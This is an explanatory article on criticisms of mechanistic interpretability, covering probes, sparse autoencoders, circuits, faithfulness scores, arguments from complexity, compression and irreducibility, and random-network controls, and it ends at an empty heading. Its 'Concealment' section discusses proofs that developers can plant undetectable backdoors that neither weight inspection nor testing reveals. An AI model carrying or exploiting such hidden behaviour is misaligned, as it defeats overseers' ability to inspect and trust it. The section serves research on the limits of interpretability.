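# Criticism of mechanistic interpretability: what the evidence says about single results, methods and the whole field

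## What mechanistic interpretability claims and what its critics object to

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and how they affect one another. A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units arranged in layers. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on, and developers seldom know how a finished network arrives at its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that researchers hope to use this knowledge to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their inner workings, predict how they will act in unfamiliar situations, and extract knowledge that people lack.

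Critics doubt that the findings are reliable, that a full explanation is possible, or that the research makes AI safer. The strength of each objection depends on what the researchers did and how much they concluded from it.

### Inside a model that classifies film reviews

Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A neuron is one unit of that network, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. In the simplest study, researchers feed the network a thousand reviews, record one neuron's activations and check whether they are higher for positive reviews than for negative ones.

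Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a neuron that tracks whether a review is favourable. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which were favourable, and then examined its 4,096 neurons. A threshold on that one neuron's activation classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they fixed the neuron at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained positive sentences.

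Researchers cannot count on finding one neuron per concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One unit in the film-review network, for example, might activate strongly on praise, French surnames and dates. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the representations of unrelated features overlap. A feature is a property of the input or context that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. This space has one axis for each neuron in a layer, so the layer's activations on one input form a single point.

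Two neurons can illustrate superposition. They span a plane, in which only two directions can be at right angles. Three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart, and each neuron then takes part in at least two of them. These directions interfere with each other, so a signal of strength 1 along one registers as −0.5 on each of the others. With thousands of neurons, the interference is much smaller because a vast number of directions can be nearly at right angles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition in large language models remains unproven. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have no more features than neurons.

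If a feature is a direction, a researcher can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes usually compute a weighted sum of those activations. In an invented example with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons, a review that produces activations of 1 and 2 scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, a review that produces −1 and −0.5 scores −1.0, and a cut-off at zero separates them. The pair of weights is a direction in activation space.

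Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did a real version of this search on language models that are small by today's standards. They filled a template ("I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it") with positive or negative words and looked for a sentiment direction using five methods, including a probe. In one layer of GPT2-small, the five directions roughly agreed. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

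A probe requires a researcher who already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Write h for the list of activations at one place in the model. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and learns a dictionary D of directions such that h ≈ Dz. In the standard version, training minimises

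‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term penalises a poor copy of h, the sum of the absolute values in z penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A researcher then reads the passages on which one entry of z is highest and gives it a label, say "enthusiastic praise". That label is an interpretation and needs a test of its own. Sharkey and colleagues call work that starts from the network's parts and asks what each does reverse engineering; work that starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network they call concept-based.

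Reading activations doesn't show whether they affect the output, so researchers also change them. Ablation switches off a component, or replaces its activation with an average, to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, for example from a run on a positive review into a run on a negative one, to check whether the model's verdict flips. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. When Tigges and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the negative end of the sentiment direction while it continued an enthusiastic review, the continuations became steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent.

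A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. For the template reviews in GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues proposed a circuit of nine attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. Some heads copy the sentiment of the adjective and the verb to a later, neutral word, "movie". Others read from the adjective, the verb and "movie", and pass the result to the position where the model predicts the verdict.

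### Five claims of rising strength

Work of this kind can support very different conclusions, and a paper may offer evidence for one while its title suggests another.

| Claim | In the film-review model | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be read off the activations | A probe recovers the review's sentiment | Probe accuracy on new reviews |
| The model uses the property | The verdict depends on the sentiment direction | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
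| These components suffice for the behaviour | Nine heads alone reproduce the verdicts | Replacement of everything outside the circuit |
| This is the whole mechanism | No other component contributes, on any kind of review | Tests on varied inputs and against rival explanations |
| The finding helps someone do something | An engineer can catch or correct wrong verdicts | Comparison with simpler methods on that task |

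A probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use to reach its verdict. The activations may well encode the length of a review, and a probe will recover it even if the model would reach the same verdict without it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to show that a network encodes a property and to suggest hypotheses, but not as proof that the network uses the property. A complicated probe may also compute the property itself from other information. Erasing the information and checking whether the output changes is a better test, though neither result is conclusive alone. The output may get worse because the erasure damaged neighbouring information, or stay the same because the network holds a second copy elsewhere.

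The sentiment direction passed tests of this sort, but the size of the effect varied with the text. When Tigges and colleagues ablated it in a model classifying real film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. (A model at 90% on a two-way choice would fall to about 60%.) In a model called Pythia-1.4b, they also patched only the component along the direction from one run into another. The most effective of their directions reversed every verdict on template reviews and 53.5% on real phrases that the model had already classified correctly. The direction from an ordinary probe reversed 86.4% on the templates and 16.8% on the real phrases, while a random direction reversed under 1%. The model clearly uses something close to the sentiment direction. The patching results fit two explanations for the weaker effect on real text. Other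 parts of the network may also support the verdict, or the template may have yielded only a rough estimate of the direction.

A component that the model uses may still be unable to produce the behaviour alone. To test whether a circuit suffices, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with values from some reference input and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues give corresponding scores for necessity and sufficiency. In an invented example, the full model scores 40 points above chance, the model without the nine heads scores 10, and the nine heads alone score 24. The heads' necessity is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 and their sufficiency is 24/40 = 0.6. Scores like these measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, such as a circuit, reproduces what the full model does. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary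 and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They cite no study for that range.

Even a perfect sufficiency score would not show that a circuit is the whole mechanism. The score would hold only for the inputs that the researchers tried, and the nine-head circuit comes from a single sentence pattern with no irony, mixed verdicts or plot summary. Components outside the circuit may handle those cases. A different set of components might also pass the same test, in which case the evidence would lack identifiability, which requires that the available observations fit only one explanation. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that using a direction to steer a chatbot towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

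Practical value is a separate question. An engineer who knows which heads produce a wrong verdict may change them and find that other components compensate, or that the repair fails on another kind of text. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. A result can also be useful without much understanding. Radford and colleagues could classify sentiment with their single neuron but had no account of how the network computed its activation. The relevant comparison for usefulness is with a baseline, the simplest method that could do the same task. An existing classifier built on short word sequences scored 91.87% on the same IMDB reviews, 0.43 points below the neuron, and the best system of the time scored 94.09%.

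### Four targets of criticism

Objections to these claims range from criticism of a single result to doubts about the whole field. A researcher who finds that the nine-head circuit fails on sarcastic reviews is criticising a single result. The blog Astral Codex Ten criticises a method. It reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different maps, which generally did no better than simpler techniques at jobs such as lie detection. A team at Google DeepMind has also published disappointing results of its own with sparse autoencoders. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the goal of complete reverse-engineering, arguing that researchers cannot understand systems this complex through their parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe note in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI question the value of the whole field.

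Reverse-engineering gave the field its identity, so criticism of that goal is easily mistaken for criticism of the whole field. Many of the field's researchers have since given up on completeness. Ambitious interpretability still aims at near-complete reverse-engineering, while pragmatic interpretability aims to solve chosen practical problems with whatever internal or external method works. A proof that nobody could ever fully explain a large network would end the ambitious programme, but it wouldn't change how well a pragmatic researcher's film-review monitor works. A blanket argument, one that purports to count against all interpretability work whatever its method or result, would have to count against that monitor too.

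### What "mechanistic" refers to

Critics and defenders also often have different bodies of work in mind, since the word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses:

- a narrow technical one, for research that explains a network's outputs by causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations;
- a broad technical one, for any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations and weights;
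- a narrow cultural one, for whatever comes out of a particular community of researchers;
- a broad cultural one, for all research on interpreting AI, language models above all.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began in 2020. They were studying image classifiers, and the name distinguished their work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The movement then turned to language models, where researchers in natural language processing had been training probes and ablating neurons for years. The newcomers, many of whom were drawn to the subject by concern about existential risk, seldom cited these researchers and shared their own work mainly on blogs and forums. By then, whether work was called mechanistic depended more on who did it than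 on the techniques they used. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, in which he counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique.

Whether the sentiment studies count as mechanistic depends on which definition is used. A probe that reads sentiment from activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but not in the narrow one until someone intervenes on the direction it found. Radford and colleagues intervened on their neuron, but the narrow cultural sense excludes their work because they published it three years before the term existed. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which only a complete causal path from input to output qualifies. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most of the movement's own early work.

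Barez and colleagues use the narrow technical sense, which requires work to examine a model's internals and make causal claims backed by intervention. A purely correlational probe falls outside that definition, so evidence that one misled its users does not count against mechanistic interpretability, and the field's defenders cannot claim its successes. The narrow cultural sense distorts the record in another way. Popular guides to the field often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, after researchers in natural language processing had already criticized probing studies for lacking proper baselines.

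## Arguments that large networks cannot be understood through their parts

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability argue from general facts about large networks, such as their size, rather than from experimental results. They conclude that research on the parts cannot deliver what its supporters hope for. If one of these arguments held for all such research, nobody would need to check probes and circuits one by one.

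In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob proposes a test for such arguments. He was replying to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose objections concern safety. Vaintrob takes a blanket critic to claim that interpretability fails to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of plausible futures. One concrete scenario in which it does help is enough to refute that claim, if the scenario's probability is more than negligible. Vaintrob doesn't consider any of his own scenarios more likely than not, and a critic who says only that the research will probably disappoint can accept all of them.

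### Complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a system with huge numbers of weakly connected components has properties that a smaller collection of the same components lacks, so scientists look for regularities at a higher level. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider today's AI models to be systems of this kind, and conclude that researchers probably can't explain them by building up from neurons and circuits. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the components matters more than any component alone.

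Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also compares AI with biology, but he does so to reject the claim that nobody can achieve interpretability in any meaningful sense. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that biologists don't seem discouraged by the difficulty of their own work.

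The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people designed the training code but not the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers can inspect every weight and compute any activation in the trained network, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

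Full access to a neural network makes experiments much easier than they are on a brain. Beren, a commenter who has worked in neuroscience, made this point in a reply to Peter S. Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability*. A researcher can run copies of the same network, read all its activations at once and change any of them exactly. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and get only noisy recordings from a tiny fraction of the cells of interest. These advantages make it hard to argue that animal brains can be understood but networks can't, though they don't show that anyone will understand a large network soon.

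If the complexity argument is sound, neurons and circuits are the wrong place to start. That counts against the goal of complete reverse-engineering and against methods that work upwards from single components, but not against looking inside models. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its unit of analysis. Researchers use it to identify a characteristic in a model's activations and then amplify or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report uses such as making models more honest and more robust to adversarial attacks, and having them unlearn knowledge with dangerous applications.

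Tigges and colleagues did something very similar when they steered a model along the sentiment direction, and their study is mechanistic even in the narrow technical sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore object to one level of analysis within mechanistic interpretability, and a pragmatic researcher could follow their advice without leaving the field.

Vaintrob agrees with much of this. He thinks complete understanding down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and he expects higher-level descriptions to work because of a property called separation of scales. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without modelling variations in the steel's crystal structure, because these affect the bridge only through large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. A language model might have a similar division between small circuits, such as those that associate names, and larger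 mechanisms, such as a grammatical parser or an encoding of a chess position. If only a few of the larger mechanisms are active at each word, a monitor could check them with little computation.

Nobody has shown that large language models divide in this way, and Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt that they do. Supporters of higher-level descriptions often cite the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of the atoms. This works because atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. The same problem applies to artificial networks, because training gives different units different weights. It weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's analogy between AI and the weather as much as it weakens Vaintrob's scenario. Only experiments can settle whether a given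 network has useful regularities at a higher level. The sentiment direction is modest evidence that some networks do.

### Compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people need an explanation short enough to hold in mind, and that any explanation that short must leave out some of what a model does. A model's capabilities are contained in its weights, which take up terabytes in the most advanced models, while the explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the paragraph to omit the long tail of unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where risks arise.

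Lillicrap and Kording had made a similar argument with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has written down a comparable set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list would leave out others that contain a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable networks to be even harder to summarise, because so much knowledge of the world consists of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts cannot be worked out from a general principle.

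Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turned the idea into a theorem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. Take an input X and the output Y that should follow it. Write Q(Y|X) for the probability that the model gives to Y, |e| for the number of characters in an explanation of the model's behaviour on X, L for the number of bits per character, and C(Y|X) for the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. On average, and leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant,

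−log Q(Y|X) + L·|e| ≥ C(Y|X)

The first term is small when the model predicts well, so if the task is complex and the model is good at it, the explanation has to be long. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical answer takes a 10,000-bit program and the first term is 2,000 bits. The explanation for a single input then needs about 8,000 bits, or some 1,140 characters at 7 bits each.

The result depends on a strict definition of an explanation. Suzuki and Wang require complete faithfulness, meaning that a program can use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. A model's weights and source code meet that standard, but they are too long for a person to read in practice. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading around the clock takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which they call extremely small for 2026,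 takes up 28 billion bits at 4 bits per parameter, so reading it would take seven years. Someone who explains how the film-review model produces its verdicts isn't trying to replace the weights.

The theorem is much less restrictive when the question is narrower. A chatbot that writes a 500-word film review produces a complex output, and a completely faithful explanation of the probabilities of all possible reviews may have to be long. If a researcher asks only whether the review will be favourable, there are two possible answers, and a very short program can print either one. C(Y|X) is then never more than a small constant, so the inequality no longer requires a long explanation. The researcher may be able to explain the verdict with a sentiment direction and a few attention heads. The theorem does not rule out such an explanation, though it does not guarantee that the explanation is correct.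 Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They leave explanations that are only partly faithful to future work.

A short explanation of one behaviour can still have exceptions. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be a complete description of what the model computes, so the model could not have been much more complex than the explanation. The same holds for a single behaviour, unless the behaviour is itself simple. The exceptions may be as rare as one input in a billion, and the proof does not show that they are dangerous. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a plausible reason to worry about them, since simple rules tend to fail on unusual inputs.

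The sentiment studies show how a researcher can deal with this. Patching the sentiment direction had a much weaker effect on real phrases than on template reviews, so a researcher can state the range of text on which the explanation holds and rely on other checks elsewhere. Restricting the range never makes the task harder, since Rao proves that, for a fixed length, the best explanation for a group of similar inputs is at least as accurate as the best one for all inputs. Rao also claims that these local explanations can be much shorter, but the claim covers only functions whose output changes at a limited rate, and its proof leaves out the bits needed to store the function's value in each small region.

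Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task, C(Y|X). They hypothesize that it is large for language, since no program wrote text well until large models arrived. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) suggests that researchers may yet find more compact descriptions of trained networks, for instance by identifying what all well-performing sets of weights have in common. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this. They would count it as success if engineers had a language in which they could write a strong Go player or image classifier without training it, but they had no such language to offer in 2019.

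If the compression argument is sound, no explanation of a large model can be short, complete and exactly right all at once. That is a serious objection to ambitious interpretability if the aim is for one person to hold the whole explanation in mind. But the argument allows a long explanation that researchers consult one part at a time, as engineers do with an operating system's source code. It also does not apply to the film-review monitor or any other result with a stated and limited scope.

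### Irreducibility

A system is computationally irreducible when nobody can work out what it will do in fewer steps than the system itself takes. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that people and AIs can't expect to find a shortcut for predicting such a system, because they also have to compute its behaviour and their computations are no more sophisticated than its own.

Park applies the idea to AI, reasoning that ecosystems and brains are often irreducible and that a highly capable AI interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the AI does in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and data about its circuits would not make the prediction faster. His example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a predictive model of the brain from the bottom up, which he believes failed because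 of irreducibility. Beren replied that a single project can also fail because of mismanagement and inflated goals.

The argument is about predicting a model's behavior without running it, but most interpretability methods do run the model. For example, a monitor on the film-review model reads the sentiment direction while the model processes a review, and activation patching requires at least two runs.

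Irreducibility also rules out less prediction than its name suggests. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) examines several definitions of it and finds that each rules out only prediction that must work for every case, over unlimited time or with unlimited precision. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule sets each cell's colour from the three nearest cells in the row above. Wolfram regards the automaton called Rule 110 as irreducible. Yet when researchers merge its neighbouring cells into blocks and track only the blocks, the pattern can follow a simpler rule that is easy to predict, though the simplification may discard nearly everything of interest. One of the simpler rules is Rule 0, which turns every cell white, so a prediction based on it is correct but gives almost no information about the original pattern.

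Park accepts that simplified models can make robust predictions about irreducible systems, though only about a limited range of things. The question is then whether that range includes anything useful. Erik Jenner, replying to the essay, gave the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. Nobody can list its moves in advance without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could still predict that it would win. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would make human beings irreducible too, yet people predict one another quite well from their goals and habits.

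Park agreed with Beth. He told Beren that he mainly doubted that interpretability would progress quickly enough to make advanced AI safe in a short time. He may be right about the pace of research, but his forecast doesn't follow from irreducibility. If his premises hold, researchers cannot work out everything a very capable AI will do in a new environment from its circuits alone. This limits one aim of complete reverse-engineering, which is to predict such behavior, but it doesn't affect individual findings about a model's mechanisms.

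### Concealment

A different kind of argument comes from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden way of making a model misbehave, known only to whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain training algorithms, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with access to the full weights and training data. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. A critic can infer that the weights of a large network can encode behaviour that no inspection would reveal, and that interpretability therefore cannot certify a model as safe.

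Vaintrob accepts that networks have this capacity and expects nearly all future designs to have it too, but he disputes that ordinary training uses it. He thinks the algorithms that networks can learn through training are special and "not-maximally-cryptographic", a term he admits is vague. He compares this with software, where no general method can prove how every possible program will behave, but engineers formally verify many important programs, including versions of the Linux kernel.

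The cryptographic result is consistent with Vaintrob's distinction, since it requires a developer who sets out to plant the backdoor. It doesn't confirm his view of ordinary training, which he supports with intuition about learned algorithms but no proof or experiment. His reply also offers little reassurance to a company that obtains a model from a developer it doesn't trust, because that developer may have planted a backdoor.

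If sound, the argument shows that no inspection can guarantee the absence of hidden behaviour in every possible network. This applies to all methods of inspection, so it comes closer to being a criticism of the whole field than the arguments from complexity, compression or irreducibility do. But it only undermines claims that a model contains nothing harmful. A researcher who finds a sentiment direction and reverses the model's verdicts by patching it has evidence of a mechanism, whatever else is hidden in the weights. The argument also gives no reason to prefer testing a model from the outside, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also describes backdoors that testers cannot find by giving the model inputs and checking its outputs. A malicious developer can add one of these to any model.

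## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

One way to test the method that produced a probe or circuit is a negative control, in which researchers run the method on a system known to lack what they are looking for. In interpretability, this is usually a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, its convincing explanations of trained networks are weaker evidence than they seemed.

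### The dead salmon

The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Their software divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and tested each one for a change in signal while the photographs were shown. Each test gave a p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if there is only noise. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column counted as active.

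The error came from the number of tests. A typical scan of this kind has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass a threshold of one in a thousand through noise alone. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for this, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. Of 260 comparable studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 reported results without the correction. Bennett and colleagues wrote that they were asking researchers to use corrections that every major software package already offered, not accusing brain imaging as a field.

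Suppose a researcher runs 260 tests on a neural network, each for a correlation between some internal quantity and the sentiment of a review, and no such correlation exists. At p < 0.05, an average of 260 × 0.05 = 13 tests will look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/260, or about 0.0002. The expected number of false positives falls from 13 to 0.05, so most studies of this kind would report none. The stricter threshold also excludes real but weak correlations, such as one with a p-value of 0.001. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results.

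A large search is not a problem if the effect is strong enough. Radford and colleagues examined 4,096 neurons, and about 205 of them would pass a test for correlation with sentiment at p < 0.05 by chance. But chance does not produce a neuron that classifies 92% of film reviews correctly.

### Probes and saliency maps

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the salmon study with BERT, a language model from Google, after replacing its weights with random ones. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested the main directions of variation in each layer for a correlation with sentiment, and some passed p < 0.05. The experiment deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear once it is applied.

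A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss. A random network assigns each word an arbitrary vector, but it's the same vector every time the word occurs. The average over a sentence therefore depends on which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that sentences containing "wonderful" tend to be positive. Words alone predict the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, as the older classifier built on short word sequences showed.

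The paper's remedy is to compare the probe with probes on random networks instead of with guessing. If B is the number of random networks, and k is the number of them on which a probe does at least as well as on the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers were starting to score higher. A larger sample might reveal a difference. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) warn brain researchers not to treat an effect below the significance threshold as zero, and that caution applies here too. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only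 BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks.

Researchers had already used random networks to test saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map that explains a model must change when the model's weights change. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on gradients is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. The team compared maps from image classifiers before and after randomising the weights, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. They also compared maps from models trained on correct labels with maps from models trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the weights and the training data.

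Later work suggests that a failed test can reflect the design of the test as well as a fault in the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images, because a map may highlight a single prominent object whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted the right object in a trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the way researchers randomise the weights also matters, and that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomisation.

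### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model to label them and score the labels. The language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. It is then given passages with certain words marked, and judges from the description whether those words activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

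Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several versions of the same models with random weights. They also ran trained models on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it occurred. They scored 100 features for each autoencoder.

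Trained and random models had similar scores, which overlapped in the largest model, while scores for the noise version stayed near 0.5. The scores also depended little on the quality of the autoencoder. On a model with a billion parameters, autoencoders with very small dictionaries reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately but scored about as well.

The features of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. In the largest model before any training, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training simulators or sports shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe accurately, but it responds to a string of letters rather than a meaning. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread across words. If pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on word i, the entropy is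 −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 for a feature active on a single word and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight words. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise. High entropy alone is weak evidence that a feature tracks meaning, because features in the noise version also had high entropy and their descriptions failed. Only trained models had features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions.

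A random network may yield readable features because its input already has a sparse structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W. The output is Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse z along new directions, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more. Under either explanation, the autoencoder may be correctly describing what the random network does, even though the network does little.

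Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They tested one family of models and used one language model as the labeller. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing meaningful from trained models, and they cite two earlier studies that found a clear difference between trained and random networks, one on single-layer language models and one on chess models.

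### Mappings onto algorithms

Interventions can fail the same control, even though they test what activations do and not only what someone can read from them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, which treats a network as implementing an algorithm if changes to the network's activations have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables.

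In one of their tasks, a language model has to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver's name is the first or second of the two. To test it, the researchers train a map that translates the model's activations into a form in which one part stands for the variable. They replace that part with its value from a sentence where the giver is in the other position, translate back, and check whether the model now outputs the other name. The share of correct outcomes is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

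With a flexible enough map, this accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a different task, comparing pairs of inputs, it exceeded 80% for a small random network.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof requires that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It does not cover the random models, because they don't perform the task, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments. The theorem holds for much the same reason that complicated probes cause trouble. If the activations preserve the whole input, an unrestricted map can contain the algorithm itself and set the activations to whatever values make the network output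 the algorithm's answer.

Restricting the map to linear functions, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, helps. The accuracy of these maps tracked the performance of a 410-million-parameter model as it learned the task, and came close to 100% only once training was complete. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to trust linear maps in general, and some linear maps scored higher than the model did on the task. Testing the map on new data also helps. A flexible map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another, so it had not captured a general rule about who receives the mango.

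Tigges and colleagues' patching experiments are less vulnerable to this problem, because a map limited to a single direction can do very little of the computation credited to the model, and because patching a random direction had almost no effect.

### Matching the control to the claim

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, so a positive result on it may be correct. Researchers can credit training only with the difference between the results on the trained network and the random one. The appropriate kind of randomness depends on the claim being tested.

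*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether probes on a small Pythia model could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The control kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and randomised the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones, and the difference between the two was clear by the last layers. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of their accuracy to the layers. Randomising the whole network would not have isolated the layers' contribution either, because the embeddings are also trained.

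The film-review model can serve to match other claims to controls:

| Claim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model information about sentiment | The same network with all its weights random |
| The layers add to what the embeddings contain | Trained embeddings, random layers |
| One particular layer does the work | Random weights in that layer only |
| The probe reads sentiment and doesn't just fit any labels | The same probe on shuffled labels |
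| This direction has a special effect on the verdict | A random direction in the trained model |
| The model acquired the mechanism along with the skill | Copies of the model from earlier in training |

The size of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained model more than the same model before training did. They suspect that training changes the scale of the weights. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting point could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the model learned.

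### From a method to one of its findings

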